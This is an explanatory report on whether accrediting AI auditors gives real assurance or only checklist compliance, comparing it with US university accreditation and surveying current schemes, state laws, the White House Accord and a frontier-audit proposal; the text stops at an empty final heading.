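# Accreditation of AI auditors: real assurance or checklist compliance

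## What accrediting an AI auditor means, and how universities are accredited

An AI auditor is an outside person or firm that examines an AI system, or the company that develops it, and reports a finding. An auditor that mainly tests models is usually called an "evaluator". The field is young, and buyers have few ways to tell good work from bad. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government counted more than 524 companies in the British market for "AI assurance", a wider category that includes auditing. It acknowledged that the quality of what they sell is unclear.

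Older trades often deal with this problem through accreditation. An accreditor examines the auditing firm and formally declares it competent and impartial enough to do a stated kind of work. Governments and standards bodies have begun to do the same for AI auditors. This may make audits better at finding faults, or it may mainly reward firms that keep good records. There is little evidence from AI either way, because few AI auditors have been accredited for long. Universities have been accredited for much longer. American colleges formed their first accrediting associations in the late 19th century, and the federal government has been approving the accreditors since 1952.

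### The chain of approval

Suppose a company sells an AI tool that screens job applicants, and wants to convince a customer that it manages the tool's risks. It hires an auditor, who compares the company's procedures with a published standard, finds that they meet it, and issues a certificate. The customer has never heard of the auditor, so the certificate alone gives little assurance. It gives more if an accreditor has examined the auditor and the customer has some reason to trust the accreditor.

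| Who vouches | For what | What the statement covers |
|---|---|---|
| Standards committee | The standard | Experts agreed on these requirements |
| Government, or other accreditors | The accreditor | It is competent, consistent and impartial |
| Accreditor | The auditor | It can do a stated kind of audit competently and impartially |
| Auditor | The developer or its AI system | The standard's requirements are met |
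| Developer | The AI system | It works as described |

Each level has its own standards. Accreditors work to ISO/IEC 17011. The British edition, BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 17011:2017* (2017), covers their competence, consistent operation and impartiality. Auditors follow standards on how to run an audit or a test. The developer in the example might be trying to meet ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, which are the policies and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI.

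The accreditor's own authority can come from government, contracts or market acceptance, among other sources, according to *Conformity assessment* (2020), the glossary that the international standards organisations ISO and IEC publish for this field. Accreditors can also examine one another, which the glossary calls peer assessment.

The chain is weakest at its two ends. At the top, nobody vouches for the quality of the standard. A committee can agree on requirements that have little to do with whether an AI system causes harm, and everyone below it can then do their job perfectly and still produce an accurate but useless certificate. The UK government had a similar worry that, because best practice in AI assurance is still emerging, certifying today's methods could suggest a consensus that does not exist. At the other end, a certificate for a management system covers the developer's procedures.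 Unless the auditor also tested the hiring tool, the customer must still trust the developer about how it treats applicants.

Under the ISO/IEC definitions, accreditation applies to specific activities, so accreditation to certify management systems does not show that a firm can test models. Hiring an outside consultant does not by itself make an audit independent. If the developer controls the consultant's work, the glossary still classes the audit as "first-party", the same category as a company checking itself.

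### Accreditation, certification, licensing and registration

People use these four words loosely, and AI policy documents are no exception.

In the field of standards, *accreditation* is a formal statement about a body that assesses others. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service, has been piloting accreditation for firms that want to certify AI management systems.

*Certification* is a formal statement that a product, person, process or management system meets a stated standard. For example, UKAS accredits those firms, and they certify AI developers under ISO/IEC 42001.

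*Licensing* is a government's permission to do a kind of work. In recent US laws and bills, an "independent verification organization" (IVO) is an outside body that a state licenses or designates to assess AI systems.

*Registration* puts a person or firm on a list, usually after a check of qualifications. The UK government reports that BCS, the British professional body for computing, has called for registration of AI assurance professionals.

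A scheme that registers individual auditors or accredits firms gives less assurance about the audits than its name may suggest, because an approved auditor can work for a badly run firm and a well-run firm can use a poor test.

### What a pass is worth

Real assurance, in the sense that matters to someone relying on an audit, is a verdict that is much less likely to be favourable when the thing examined is bad than when it is good. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact:

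odds of bad after a pass = odds of bad before the audit × P(pass given bad) / P(pass given good)

"Odds" here means the chance that a system is bad divided by the chance that it is good, and P(pass given bad) is the probability that the auditor passes a bad system. "Bad" has to mean unfit for the purpose at hand, which may differ from failing the written standard.

An invented example shows how the ratio affects the odds that a system is bad after it passes an audit. Suppose one AI system in five is bad, so the odds before any audit are 1 to 4. Auditor A passes 95% of good systems and 20% of bad ones. Its ratio is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, which lowers the odds after a pass to 1 to 19. Out of 100 systems, A passes 76 of the 80 good ones and 4 of the 20 bad ones, so 5% of the systems it passes are bad. Auditor B passes 95% of both good and bad systems, so its ratio is 1 and 20% of the systems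 it passes are bad, the same share as before the audit.

Being stricter would not necessarily help B. If it failed systems at random until its overall pass rate fell to 80%, it would match A's pass rate, but its verdicts would still carry no information. A would gain little by failing fewer good systems. If it passed all of them, the share of bad systems among its passes would fall only from 5% to about 4.8%, whereas halving the number of bad systems it passes would cut that share to about 2.6%. Most of the value lies in catching bad systems, which is hard to observe because measuring P(pass given bad) requires knowing which systems were bad.

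Suppose, still with invented numbers, that half of all auditors work like A and half like B, and that each half audits the same number of systems. About 13% of the systems that pass are bad. An accreditor that admits only the A type cuts this to 5%. An accreditor that cannot tell the types apart leaves it at 13% and adds a seal, which may persuade customers to rely more on the audits. B could keep better files than A. Accreditation could also help if preparing for it taught B to audit like A.

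The main concern is checklist compliance, in which an auditor meets the written requirements but the accreditor's verdict depends little on the quality of the auditor's work. Researchers who study organisations describe two ways this can happen. Policy-practice decoupling means adopting a rule on paper without changing daily work, as when an auditor writes a testing procedure for the accreditor's visit and never uses it. Means-ends decoupling means following a rule that doesn't achieve its purpose, as when an auditor runs every required test but the tests miss the faults that matter. An accreditor who watched the auditor at work might well notice the first problem but not the second, because the auditor would be running the tests as required.

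### How a university gains and keeps accreditation

In the late 19th century, the United States had no agreed boundary between high school and college. *An Overview of Accreditation of Higher Education in the United States* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) traces accreditation to the voluntary associations that colleges formed to draw one, which required applicants to be reviewed by existing members. In 1952 the federal government started listing approved accreditors to decide where Korean War veterans could spend their education benefits, and the Higher Education Act of 1965 extended the arrangement to federal student aid in general.

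A review begins with the self-study, a report in which the university compares itself with the accreditor's standards, explains how it knows that it meets them, and describes how it plans to improve. eCFR's *Title 34* (2024), which contains the federal education regulations, obliges accreditors to require a self-study.

A team of outsiders then visits. Most are academics and administrators from other universities, usually ones that the same accreditor has approved, and they generally work unpaid. They read the self-study, talk to staff and students about the questions it raises, and usually finish by interviewing the university's president. The review therefore starts from the university's own document. Reviewers can follow other leads, and the accreditor must also consider information from other sources that it has substantiated, but somebody has to discover any problem the self-study leaves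 out. Federal law also required accreditors to make unannounced visits until 1998, but now only permits them.

The team writes a report on the university's strengths and weaknesses, and the university may reply in writing. The accreditor's decision-making body, often called a commission, then grants, renews, refuses or ends accreditation, or takes an intermediate step such as probation. A university that falls short normally gets time to fix the problems, up to four years under the rules in force in 2024, with extensions for good cause. Between full reviews, the accreditor collects data and periodic reports and examines major changes, such as a change of ownership. Accreditation usually comes up for renewal after five to ten years, according to *Overseeing the Overseers*, a study by the higher-education research group Ithaka S+R.

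Accreditation is legally voluntary, but few universities could do without it, because their students can get federal aid only if a government-recognised accreditor has approved the institution. The Congressional Research Service put that aid at $114.1 billion in the 2023 fiscal year, with 5,918 institutions eligible in 2022–23. A university that loses accreditation loses access to this money, according to *Higher Education* (2014), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. To be eligible, a university also needs authorisation from its state and certification by the US Department of Education, which looks at its finances and administration, while the accreditor judges the education itself. Accreditors get most of their income from annual dues and review fees paid by the institutions they accredit.

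The Department of Education leaves the accrediting of universities to accreditors, which it recognises for up to five years at a time. An accreditor applies, the public comments, and department staff study the file and may visit the accreditor or the universities it has approved. An advisory committee then holds a public meeting and makes a recommendation, and a senior official decides. The written standard covers more than paperwork. Under the definition in eCFR, an accreditor must comply with the recognition criteria and also be "effective in its application of those criteria". As of March 2024 the department recognised 37 accreditors for student aid purposes.

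Spitalniak (2026), in *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul*, reports that from July 2027 a new accreditor will no longer need two years of activity before it seeks recognition. It can instead qualify by, for instance, having standards, operating procedures and at least one application from a college or programme. An accreditor may therefore be recognised when there is little to judge except its documents. The draft of the rule, the U.S. Department of Education's *Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization* (2026), also proposed to drop "prescriptive site visit mandates", and the department says it made no substantive changes to the draft. Visits will continue because the Higher Education Act requires regular on-site inspections by accreditors whose approval can make a college eligible for student aid.

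European agencies follow much the same sequence under the shared *Standards and Guidelines for Quality Assurance in the European Higher Education Area*: a self-assessment, normally a site visit, a published report and some follow-up. The review panel includes at least one student. The agencies undergo an outside review at least every five years, and those that comply with the guidelines can join a European register. Some agencies examine whether a university's internal quality system works and leave the review of individual degree programmes to the university.

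### Two ways to draw the comparison

"Accreditation" means different things in AI auditing and higher education. Under ISO/IEC's definition, only a body that assesses others can be accredited. In those terms, an American accreditor gives a university something closer to certification. The Department of Education's approval of the accreditor, which US law calls recognition, is closer to accreditation. An AI auditor could therefore be compared to either the university or its accreditor.

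An AI auditor resembles a university when it seeks approval. It has to describe how it measures up to someone else's standards, prepare for a visit, and worry about losing a status that brings in business. The relevant evidence covers how much work a review takes, how universities learn to write for reviewers, and whether teaching and learning improve afterwards. If universities respond to accreditors mostly by producing documents, auditing firms may do the same.

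An AI auditor resembles a university accreditor when it judges developers. The developer pays the auditor, supplies much of the material it reads, and wants a favourable answer, which outsiders then rely on. The relevant evidence is the record of accreditors' decisions, above all whether weak universities are sanctioned more often than strong ones. That record is some evidence of how AI auditors may treat developers, but much weaker evidence of whether accrediting the auditors would change that treatment.

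Federal recognition of university accreditors is the closest structural match to accrediting AI auditors, because in both cases a body that judges others needs approval itself. The few findings on whether recognition made accreditors better at their job should therefore count for more than their number suggests. Ithaka S+R found little empirical research on how changes in federal accreditation policy affect student outcomes.

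## Who approves AI auditors today, and what they check

A body that approves AI auditors can read an applicant's documents, check its staff's credentials, watch it carry out an audit, or test it on cases with known answers. Only the last method directly measures how often an auditor passes something it should fail. The schemes running in December 2026 differ in which of these methods they use and in what their approved auditors examine. Some auditors look at a developer's procedures, while others test the AI system.

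### Firms that certify AI management systems

The most developed schemes cover certification bodies ("certifiers"), the firms that certify developers under ISO/IEC 42001. An accreditor judges a certifier against ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to certifiers of management systems in any field, and ISO/IEC 42006, which was published in July 2025 and adds requirements for AI.

Many of the additions concern people. Under ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), an auditor needs:

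- education or training equivalent to a university degree
- four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, plus a year or more of work on AI
- 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems
- at least ten days, or three full audits, spent auditing management systems in the past five years

The earlier audits need not have involved AI. An experienced information-security auditor with a year's work on AI could therefore meet these conditions after a three-day course. Until the end of 2027, experience of information-security audits can also replace some of the AI audit experience that the standard expects of a team leader. The team as a whole must also understand risk assessment, data quality, bias and the technology in question, such as image recognition or language processing. But the certifier itself decides how deep that knowledge must be.

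The rules on conflicts of interest leave less room for judgement. A certifier cannot advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It cannot carry out their internal audits or outsource its own work. It also needs insurance or similar cover in proportion to its clients' revenue. An accreditor can check most of this from contracts, CVs and policies.

NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form from India's accreditor of certifiers, shows how such a check works. The form lists the clauses of both standards. Beside each clause, the applicant enters the number of the document that addresses it, and NABCB's assessors mark "yes" or "no" and can add comments. One clause requires the certifier to "demonstrate that its evaluation methods are effective" when it judges its own auditors' competence. The form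 handles this requirement about results the same way it handles whether the certifier is a legal entity.

Besides reviewing documents, ANAB, the main American accreditor in this field, visits the certifier's office and watches audits, each at least once a year. ANAB's *Management Systems Accreditation Manual* (2021), which covers management systems in general, defines a witnessed audit as one that ANAB's assessors follow from beginning to end to judge whether the certifier's team is competent. ANAB assigns one assessor to each auditor. Its lead assessor selects the audits, which makes it harder for a certifier to show only its best work. If a client refuses to let ANAB watch, the certifier must remove ANAB's symbol from the client's certificate or withdraw the certificate.

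Schellman, an American audit firm, was the first certifier that ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog* describes an eight-month process. ANAB watched Schellman audit Evisort, a contract-management company, and gave feedback, which Schellman used to adjust its work. After several rounds, the process was repeated with StackAware, which sells AI risk services. An office visit followed. The process taught Schellman as much as it tested it, and may well have made it a better auditor. It is weaker evidence of how Schellman would deal with a bad client, because a company that agrees to take part in a trial like this is probably better run than most.

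UKAS in Britain also began with a pilot. In September 2025, it was watching audits in the UK, the United States, China and India. Seven certifiers were close to accreditation and 12 more were working on their applications. BSI, the British standards and certification company, was the first to be accredited, after what UKAS describes as a detailed assessment of its technical capability and management system. The pilot has since ended. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* invites further applications and lists ISO/IEC 42006 among the standards that now apply. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* also lists ISO/IEC 42006.

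BSI also holds accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from RvA, the Dutch accreditor, and from ANAB, which granted it in March 2026 (BSI, 2026). RvA likewise observes management-system certifiers at work, according to its *Implementation of IAF MD 17* (2017). Three accreditations may make BSI's certificates easier to sell abroad, but they add less assurance than three separate tests would, because the accreditors work from the same international standards.

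In August 2026 UKAS accredited PECB, a body that certifies professionals, to certify individuals as ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditors, according to PECB (2026).

### What a management-system audit tests

Suppose the company with the hiring tool applies for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In stage 1 of the audit, the auditors collect the company's documents and work out how it plans to manage AI risks. In stage 2, they check whether this management system works in practice and whether the company follows its own policies. The clauses that NABCB reproduces require them to interview people, observe work and review records, using samples. The company agrees to the audit dates in advance and can object to members of the audit team. After certification, the auditors return at least once a year, and a full re-audit normally follows after three years.

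Suppose the company's policy is to test every new version of the tool for bias against women. The auditors pick a few versions, find the test reports, and ask the staff what they did about the results. They have a good chance of discovering skipped tests, but if the company ran the tests on a small, unrepresentative set of applications, they may find nothing wrong in the records even though the tool still rejects qualified women.

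A good auditor could still object to a weak bias test, because ISO/IEC 42006 requires the audit to determine whether the management system is effective and whether the company has identified the controls it needs. The auditors must also be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the part of the management system that failed. But the required methods do not include running the tool on a new set of applications, so the auditors depend heavily on what the company has already measured.

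Before the audit, the company can declare some information too sensitive to share with the auditors, including source code, raw data and records of how well its controls work. The certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that information. If not, the audit cannot go ahead until the company arranges access. This gives the certifier some power, but using it delays paid work.

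Schellman and ANAB already disagreed about access to algorithms during Schellman's accreditation. According to Accounting Today, the process at first required companies to make their algorithms transparent. Schellman objected that few would agree, because algorithms are often trade secrets, and ANAB eventually accepted this. They then had to work out how to deal with bias and "hallucinations", the false statements that AI models sometimes produce, without seeing proprietary information.

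ISO/IEC require the certificate to state that it does not authorise the company to label its products. The audit also does not check whether the company complies with the law.

Canada's accreditor, the Standards Council of Canada, tried to narrow the gap between auditing procedures and checking products with a pilot that included reviews of individual AI products and services as well as audits of management systems. One lesson was that ISO/IEC 42001 is "intentionally general" (Sartoretto, 2025, *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*). For higher-risk uses, the council wants certifiers to combine the standard with sector- or application-specific schemes that add testable criteria and sampling rules, as food safety programmes do.

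### Firms that test AI systems

Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme approves firms that test AI applications directly. The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), runs the programme. IMDA's chief executive announced the first five accredited firms on 14 October 2026: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that each firm is accredited for specific testing skills, not for every type of AI system.

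Applicants pay no fees, and accreditation lasts 12 months. The short term suits a field where tests may be out of date within a year. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out the criteria published before the launch. The technical part compares the testing services a firm claims to offer with guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for testing applications built on large language models. The other criteria cover the firm's track record, finances, capacity, and whether its declared business matches its capabilities. A firm must also commit to doing business in Singapore. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) lists similar criteria for the programme as launched.

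The foundation describes "transparency and rigour in documentation" as central to the assessment. It also expects clear evidence and reasonable proof of a firm's findings, so its assessors may well look at real test results. They would learn more from those than from a written procedure, but they still would not learn which faults the firm missed unless they tested the same system themselves or already knew what was wrong with it. The published criteria do not mention assessors running their own tests or using systems whose faults they already know.

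The published criteria already lag behind the technology. IMDA released its guide for testing AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, on the same day it named the five firms, so the foundation probably did not assess the firms against that guide. Buyers who want an agent tested will have to check what each firm's accreditation covers.

CREST, an international not-for-profit body, accredits cybersecurity firms. Much of these firms' work is penetration testing, in which they attack a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses. In August 2026 CREST launched an accreditation for firms that test the security of AI systems. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the accreditation covers technical expertise, the competence of individual testers, methods, tools, governance, quality controls, and the evidence behind a firm's conclusions.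 The firm must also have CREST's penetration-testing accreditation, or apply for both together. The standard covers the whole system around an AI model, including its data sources, tools, and the other software that acts on its output.

Much depends on how CREST judges the competence of individual testers, which Tarre does not describe. CREST could review their CVs or give them a practical exam. An exam on a system with planted weaknesses would test them on cases where the examiners already know the answers.

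CREST has another AI accreditation with a similar name, which covers how firms use AI in their own security work. Firms have been able to gain it since July 2026, as Simpson (2026) announced for CREST. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* names the first ten accredited firms. The accreditation shows that they use AI responsibly when they attack a client's network, but not that they can find the weaknesses in an AI system.

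### Assessors under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, some makers of high-risk AI systems need an outside assessment before they can sell those systems. The assessor must be a "notified body", which an EU member state has designated. An assessor can use accreditation to support its application, but it still needs the designation.

In March 2026 RvA gave BSI temporary accreditation to assess three kinds of biometric system: those that identify people at a distance, those that infer emotions, and those that categorise people by physical or behavioural traits (BSI, 2026). BSI's announcement does not describe the evidence RvA examined or mention designation as a notified body. BSI was still being evaluated for that designation in November 2025, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification*.

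### American laws and the White House Accord

Several US states have begun to pass laws on approving AI auditors. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) summarises these laws and the bills that may follow.

Under SB 813, which California passed in September 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency designates independent verification organizations (IVOs). Applicants must demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods" for evaluating AI. Organizations that want to act as IVOs need the designation by 2028, but no developer has to hire one. A companion bill, AB 1405, will require AI auditors to join a state register by 2029. Registration helps customers identify the auditor if something goes wrong, but it is little evidence of the auditor's skill unless the state tests that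 skill first.

Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, sets up a pilot in which the state can select up to five expert-led independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets. With so few IVOs, officials could examine each one closely and compare their findings, though Kalkar and colleagues do not mention any plan to do so.

Illinois took a different approach with SB 315, which became law in July 2026. From 2028, developers of the largest and most capable AI models must undergo an annual independent audit of catastrophic risks. The auditors must be qualified professionals, but Kalkar and colleagues mention no body that would approve them. The developer would presumably decide who counts as qualified, until the state or a court disagreed.

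Other proposals would license independent verification organizations (IVOs). An Ohio bill from December 2025 would create a voluntary licence for IVOs that show they are independent of the AI industry and use sufficiently rigorous methods. In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce. A separate federal discussion draft would give most of the licensing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body. Virginia has asked a state commission to study whether IVOs would be useful.

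Many of these measures acknowledge that there are no settled standards for judging AI systems or the IVOs themselves, and refer to existing guidance instead. This makes the approving agency's job harder, because if a law requires "documented methods" and nobody has agreed which methods work, officials will find it easiest to check the documentation.

The nearest deadline comes from the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. The six companies that signed it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company has promised, and the entry on this point reads only "Hire an external auditor". It sets no qualifications for the auditor and no date by which the auditor must finish. The companies have until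 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls, so an auditor who starts on time may have no agreed standards to audit against for the first month.

### How many schemes test performance

The table compares the evidence that each scheme's published description mentions. "Not stated" means that the description leaves the point open.

| Scheme | Who approves the auditor | Documents | Staff credentials or expertise | Watched audits | Known cases |
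|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certifiers under ISO/IEC 42001 | UKAS, ANAB, RvA and other national accreditors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme | AI Verify Foundation | Yes | Yes, for the firm | Not stated | Not stated |
| CREST's Security Testing of AI | CREST | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Biometric assessments under the EU AI Act | RvA accredits, a member state designates | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
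| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| California AB 1405 | State register | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Connecticut's pilot | The state | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody named | – | Law requires "qualified professionals" | – | – |
| White House Accord | Nobody named | – | – | – | – |

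No scheme in the table publicly commits to testing auditors on cases with known answers. CREST might use such cases when it examines individual testers, and RvA might have used them before it accredited BSI for biometric systems. Even if both did, this kind of testing would still be uncommon among the schemes.

Only the accreditors of management-system certifiers are on record as watching audits. An assessor who sits through an audit can spot a team that does not understand AI, skips steps or gives in when the client objects. Faults that the auditor missed are harder to spot, because the assessor sees much the same documents and interviews and usually has no independent knowledge of whether the client's AI is bad, so both can overlook the same problem. The auditor may also work more carefully than usual because someone is watching.

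Firms that mainly examine procedures therefore receive the closest scrutiny. Firms that test AI systems are approved largely on their methods, staff and track record. Illinois and the White House Accord call for auditors to examine the developers of some of the most powerful models, but neither arrangement names anyone to approve those auditors.

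## The case that accreditation will make AI audits trustworthy

Supporters of accreditation expect lenient AI auditors to drive out careful ones if nobody intervenes, because customers cannot easily tell a careful audit from a lenient one and lenient auditors can charge less. They argue that an accreditor could prevent this by setting minimum requirements for entry, policing conflicts of interest and removing auditors whose work is poor. If every auditor also worked to the same standard, customers could compare their findings.

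### Why careful auditors lose business

The economic argument comes from Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which uses second-hand cars as its example. The seller knows whether a car is bad, a "lemon", but the buyer does not. Buyers therefore offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars do not sell at that price, so the average car on sale gets worse and buyers offer even less.

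Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful AI audit costs the auditor $400,000 and a lenient one $50,000. If customers could tell the two apart, a certificate from a careful auditor would bring the developer $500,000 in extra profit and one from a lenient auditor $100,000, so both would be worth buying. But customers can't tell them apart, and half the certificates come from each kind of auditor, so customers treat them all as average and any certificate brings in $300,000. No developer will pay the $400,000 that a careful auditor has to charge, so careful auditors leave the market or cut corners. Once customers realise this, a certificate brings in only $100,000, and developers who would have paid for a careful audit can't profit from one.

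The problem could be worse for audits than for cars. A driver usually notices a bad engine before long, whereas a customer who relies on a lenient audit may never learn what it missed.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem among AI developers. Responsible developers do expensive safety work, while less cautious ones can make similar claims at lower cost. Rigorous audits would expose the difference, but customers would still have to know which audits were rigorous.

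Economic theory supports minimum standards only in some cases. Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*, found that quality can deteriorate in any market where buyers know less than sellers, and that a minimum standard makes people better off in several cases. He also found that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that lemons markets are common but concluded that a minimum standard may do good or harm. To justify accreditation, its supporters therefore need to show that customers can't judge AI audits, that accreditors can, and that the benefit outweighs the harm of keeping some auditors out.

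### How accreditation could keep them in business

In the example, an accreditor that admitted only careful auditors would raise the value of a certificate back to $500,000, and careful auditors could cover their costs again. But an auditor might work carefully only until it was accredited. It would then save $350,000 per audit and could undercut every honest competitor.

This is why supporters also want accreditors to be able to remove auditors. Suppose losing accreditation would cost an auditor $7 million in future profits. Cutting corners then becomes unprofitable once each lenient audit has more than a 5% chance of leading to removal, because 5% of $7 million is the $350,000 saved. The accreditor doesn't have to catch every lenient audit, but it must be able to recognise the ones it reviews.

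Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body, which need not be part of government, approve independent verification organizations (IVOs) and check their audits. The body would re-examine some audits chosen at random, as well as high-stakes audits and those that attract credible complaints. If an auditor's conclusions lacked support, it would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. An auditor with serious or repeated failures would have to stop taking new work and could lose its approval.

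Conflict-of-interest rules deal with auditors who can find faults but have a reason not to. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps a developer design its safety controls and then audits them. A bad report would embarrass the firm as well as the developer.

Desai also argues for a shared standard. Because the White House Accord does not say who qualifies as an auditor, two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. A standard that fixed what auditors must examine, and how closely, would make their reports easier to compare, though auditors following it could still disagree about the same system.

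Kalkar and colleagues cite ABET as a precedent. ABET is a non-profit organisation that accredits American degree programmes in engineering, computing and science. Experts in the field review each programme against published criteria and periodically reassess it, and ABET has a formal appeals procedure. Its history shows that a private body can run such a system for a long time. This doesn't establish that its reviews improve engineering education, but a study of its reformed criteria offers some evidence on that question.

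Brundage and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories, which tests consumer products, as evidence that companies will pay for voluntary certification if customers avoid products without it. They also cite financial auditing, where the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The board sets standards for the auditors of listed companies and inspects their work. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that financial auditing still struggles with conflicts of interest and with auditors who follow procedure but miss larger problems.

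### Who makes the case

Many of the people making this case would profit if it were accepted. BSI (2025) warned of a "wild west" of unchecked audit providers when it published the British edition of ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers. BSI sells the standard and is one of the certifiers it covers. Its own research found that 63% of senior leaders would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation validated them. That is evidence of demand for a seal of approval, but it also means an undeserved seal could mislead many people.

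Desai runs Schellman, and her article discloses that the firm sells accredited AI assurance. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts, and independent checks on the quality of their work. She recommends accreditation "where appropriate", as one more way to verify competence and impartiality. She also asks that the standards stay practical for small developers. Small audit firms might need the same consideration, because the cost of qualifying would burden them most.

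Patrick Sullivan, vice-president of strategy and innovation at A-LIGN, another American audit firm, makes the lemons argument almost word for word. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), he argues that a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't". A-LIGN's page on him, *Patrick Sullivan*, lists ISO 42001 among the certifications the firm sells.

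Kalkar and colleagues also have a stake in IVO laws, which would create work for evaluators. Their employers include the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and Humane Intelligence.

None of this makes the argument wrong. The lemons problem would hurt careful auditors, so they should be among the first to complain. But careless auditors that already hold accreditation would make much the same argument to keep competitors out. The concern is more credible because some people outside the industry share it. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, published by the Brookings Institution, a think tank, Wheeler (2026) objects that the Accord lets AI companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

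### The most detailed proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, led by Miles Brundage of the research organisation AVERI. Some work at METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models, and not every author endorses every claim. The paper covers "frontier" developers, whose general-purpose AI is at most a year behind the best available. It defines an audit as rigorously verifying such a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require "deep, secure access to non-public information".

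By this definition, hardly anyone was auditing frontier developers at the end of 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access to a model as ordinary users. They worked under confidential contracts, usually examined a model once, and depended on the developer's goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Published reports often omitted the methods, and some didn't name the evaluator. Access may now be improving. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators with "employee-like" privileges.

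Brundage and colleagues also object that testing one model reveals too little about the company. A developer may use a riskier version internally, or may give the tested model new tools a week after the audit. The audit would be accurate for the model it covered, but customers could still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. Auditors should therefore examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, and their findings should expire when something important changes.

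The paper's safeguards for independence include:

- Lead auditors own no shares directly in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team discloses theirs.
- No single client provides so much of an audit firm's revenue that the firm can't afford to lose it. Other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15%, which may be too low for a market with so few frontier developers.
- Audit firms keep auditing strictly separate from consulting.
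- People who move between developers and audit firms observe a cooling-off period.
- Standard contract terms make it harder for a developer to shop around for a friendly auditor.
- Payment does not depend on the result, and the industry looks for alternatives to developers paying their auditors directly.

To make audits comparable, the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

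| Level | Time and access | Example of what a reader could conclude | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of several versions of a system, some internal information | A three-week test found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that are hard to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, anything the company hides |
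| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal records, staff interviews, partial access to how models work inside | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its rules for this release | Problems outside the sample, secret training of models, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access and authority to examine anything | The company has trained no undisclosed models above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties |
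| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on hardware, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

A bad developer is less likely to pass at each higher audit level, because the auditor takes less on trust. At AAL-1 the auditor mostly accepts what the company says, so a company that conceals a dangerous model will probably pass even if the auditor is excellent and accredited. A customer therefore needs to know the level of the audit as well as who carried it out.

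Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon. Price gaps this large give a developer good reason to buy the cheapest audit that customers will accept.

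Under the proposal, accredited auditors would carry out audits at AAL-2 and above. Individuals would earn a basic credential and could add specialities such as biosecurity. Firms could gain accreditation based on their credentialed staff and quality management systems, which an accreditor could assess largely from files. A separate "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, would provide a stronger check and have the power to revoke accreditation. It could, for example, have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Brundage and colleagues want this body partly because they worry that auditing will otherwise turn into box-ticking.

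### What the case predicts

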